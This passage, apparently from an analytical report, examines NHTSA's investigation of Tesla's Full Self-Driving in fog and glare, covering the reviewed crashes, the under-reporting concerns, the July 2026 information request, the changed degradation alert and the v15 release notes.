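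In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras, or did not alert the driver until immediately before the collision. NHTSA's summary closing the preliminary evaluation adds that Tesla's answers revealed further crashes in similar surroundings. In each of these, FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

NHTSA has not concluded that the cars have a safety defect. It says the data "raise concerns" about both the original software and the updated version, and in a later letter to Tesla it still refers to an "alleged defect". The nine crashes can't be used to calculate a crash rate, because NHTSA selected them for their circumstances and the distance that FSD drives in fog or glare is unknown.

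The count may also be too low. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from searching uniformly for crashes with FSD engaged, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. A miss may therefore go uncounted even when it causes a crash, if the manufacturer can't identify the crash in its records.

NHTSA reports that, by Tesla's own analysis, the update "may have affected" three of the nine crashes if the cars had been running it. That is a weaker claim than saying it would have prevented them, and it implies that Tesla identified no effect on the other six. In March, NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

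Tesla has made much stronger claims in public, saying in an April 2025 earnings call that "direct photon-counting" removes the loss of performance caused by glare. Using a sensor's raw signal could preserve faint differences that ordinary image processing discards, but it can't recover detail from saturated pixels or clear fog from the air. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has also defended dropping radar, arguing that when two kinds of sensor conflict, it is unclear which reading the software should use. But a conflict can also be a sign that one sensor has missed something, and a camera-only car lacks that check.

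NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), a letter of 2 July, put 24 sets of questions to Tesla. Several ask for what a safety case would need:

- the greatest distance at which the system detects objects in clear air, fog, smoke and glare;
- the time from when an obstruction comes into view until the system recognises it, and until it alerts the driver;
- the number of correct and false warnings from the degradation software, and its thresholds;
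- any changes since April 2023 that reduced false braking in poor visibility, and whether they increased misses.

NHTSA also asked for monthly mileage in each driving mode, but not for a breakdown by weather or light. The letter excludes conditions that a car's own equipment can handle, such as ordinary rain, which wipers clear, and darkness, which headlamps light. The investigation may therefore reveal little about the wet nights discussed earlier.

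In 2024 Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. NHTSA asked why, and requested any study of the effect on drivers. It wrote that the drivers in the nine crashes may not have known that conditions had exceeded the system's abilities. It also asked Tesla whether certain public statements were accurate, including Musk's reply that FSD "can operate in all conditions". Tesla states in a footnote on its website that the driver must supervise actively.

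Tesla's 24 answers were due on 12 August. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) moved the deadline to 23 September for eight of them, including those on the individual crashes, driver alerts and false braking. Digital Trends' *Five years, 2 million recalls, still hitting police cars* (2026) described the investigation as ongoing in October, and there appears to have been no recall or closing decision by December.

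Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026) reproduces Tesla's release notes for a version that began reaching early-access users on 21 November. Tesla claims better speed handling in bad weather and a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions, but the notes include no separate results for fog or glare. According to the notes, the new version also checks the driver's attention less strictly in the faster driving profiles. This makes drivers more dependent on the visibility warning, which came late or not at all in the crashes NHTSA reviewed.
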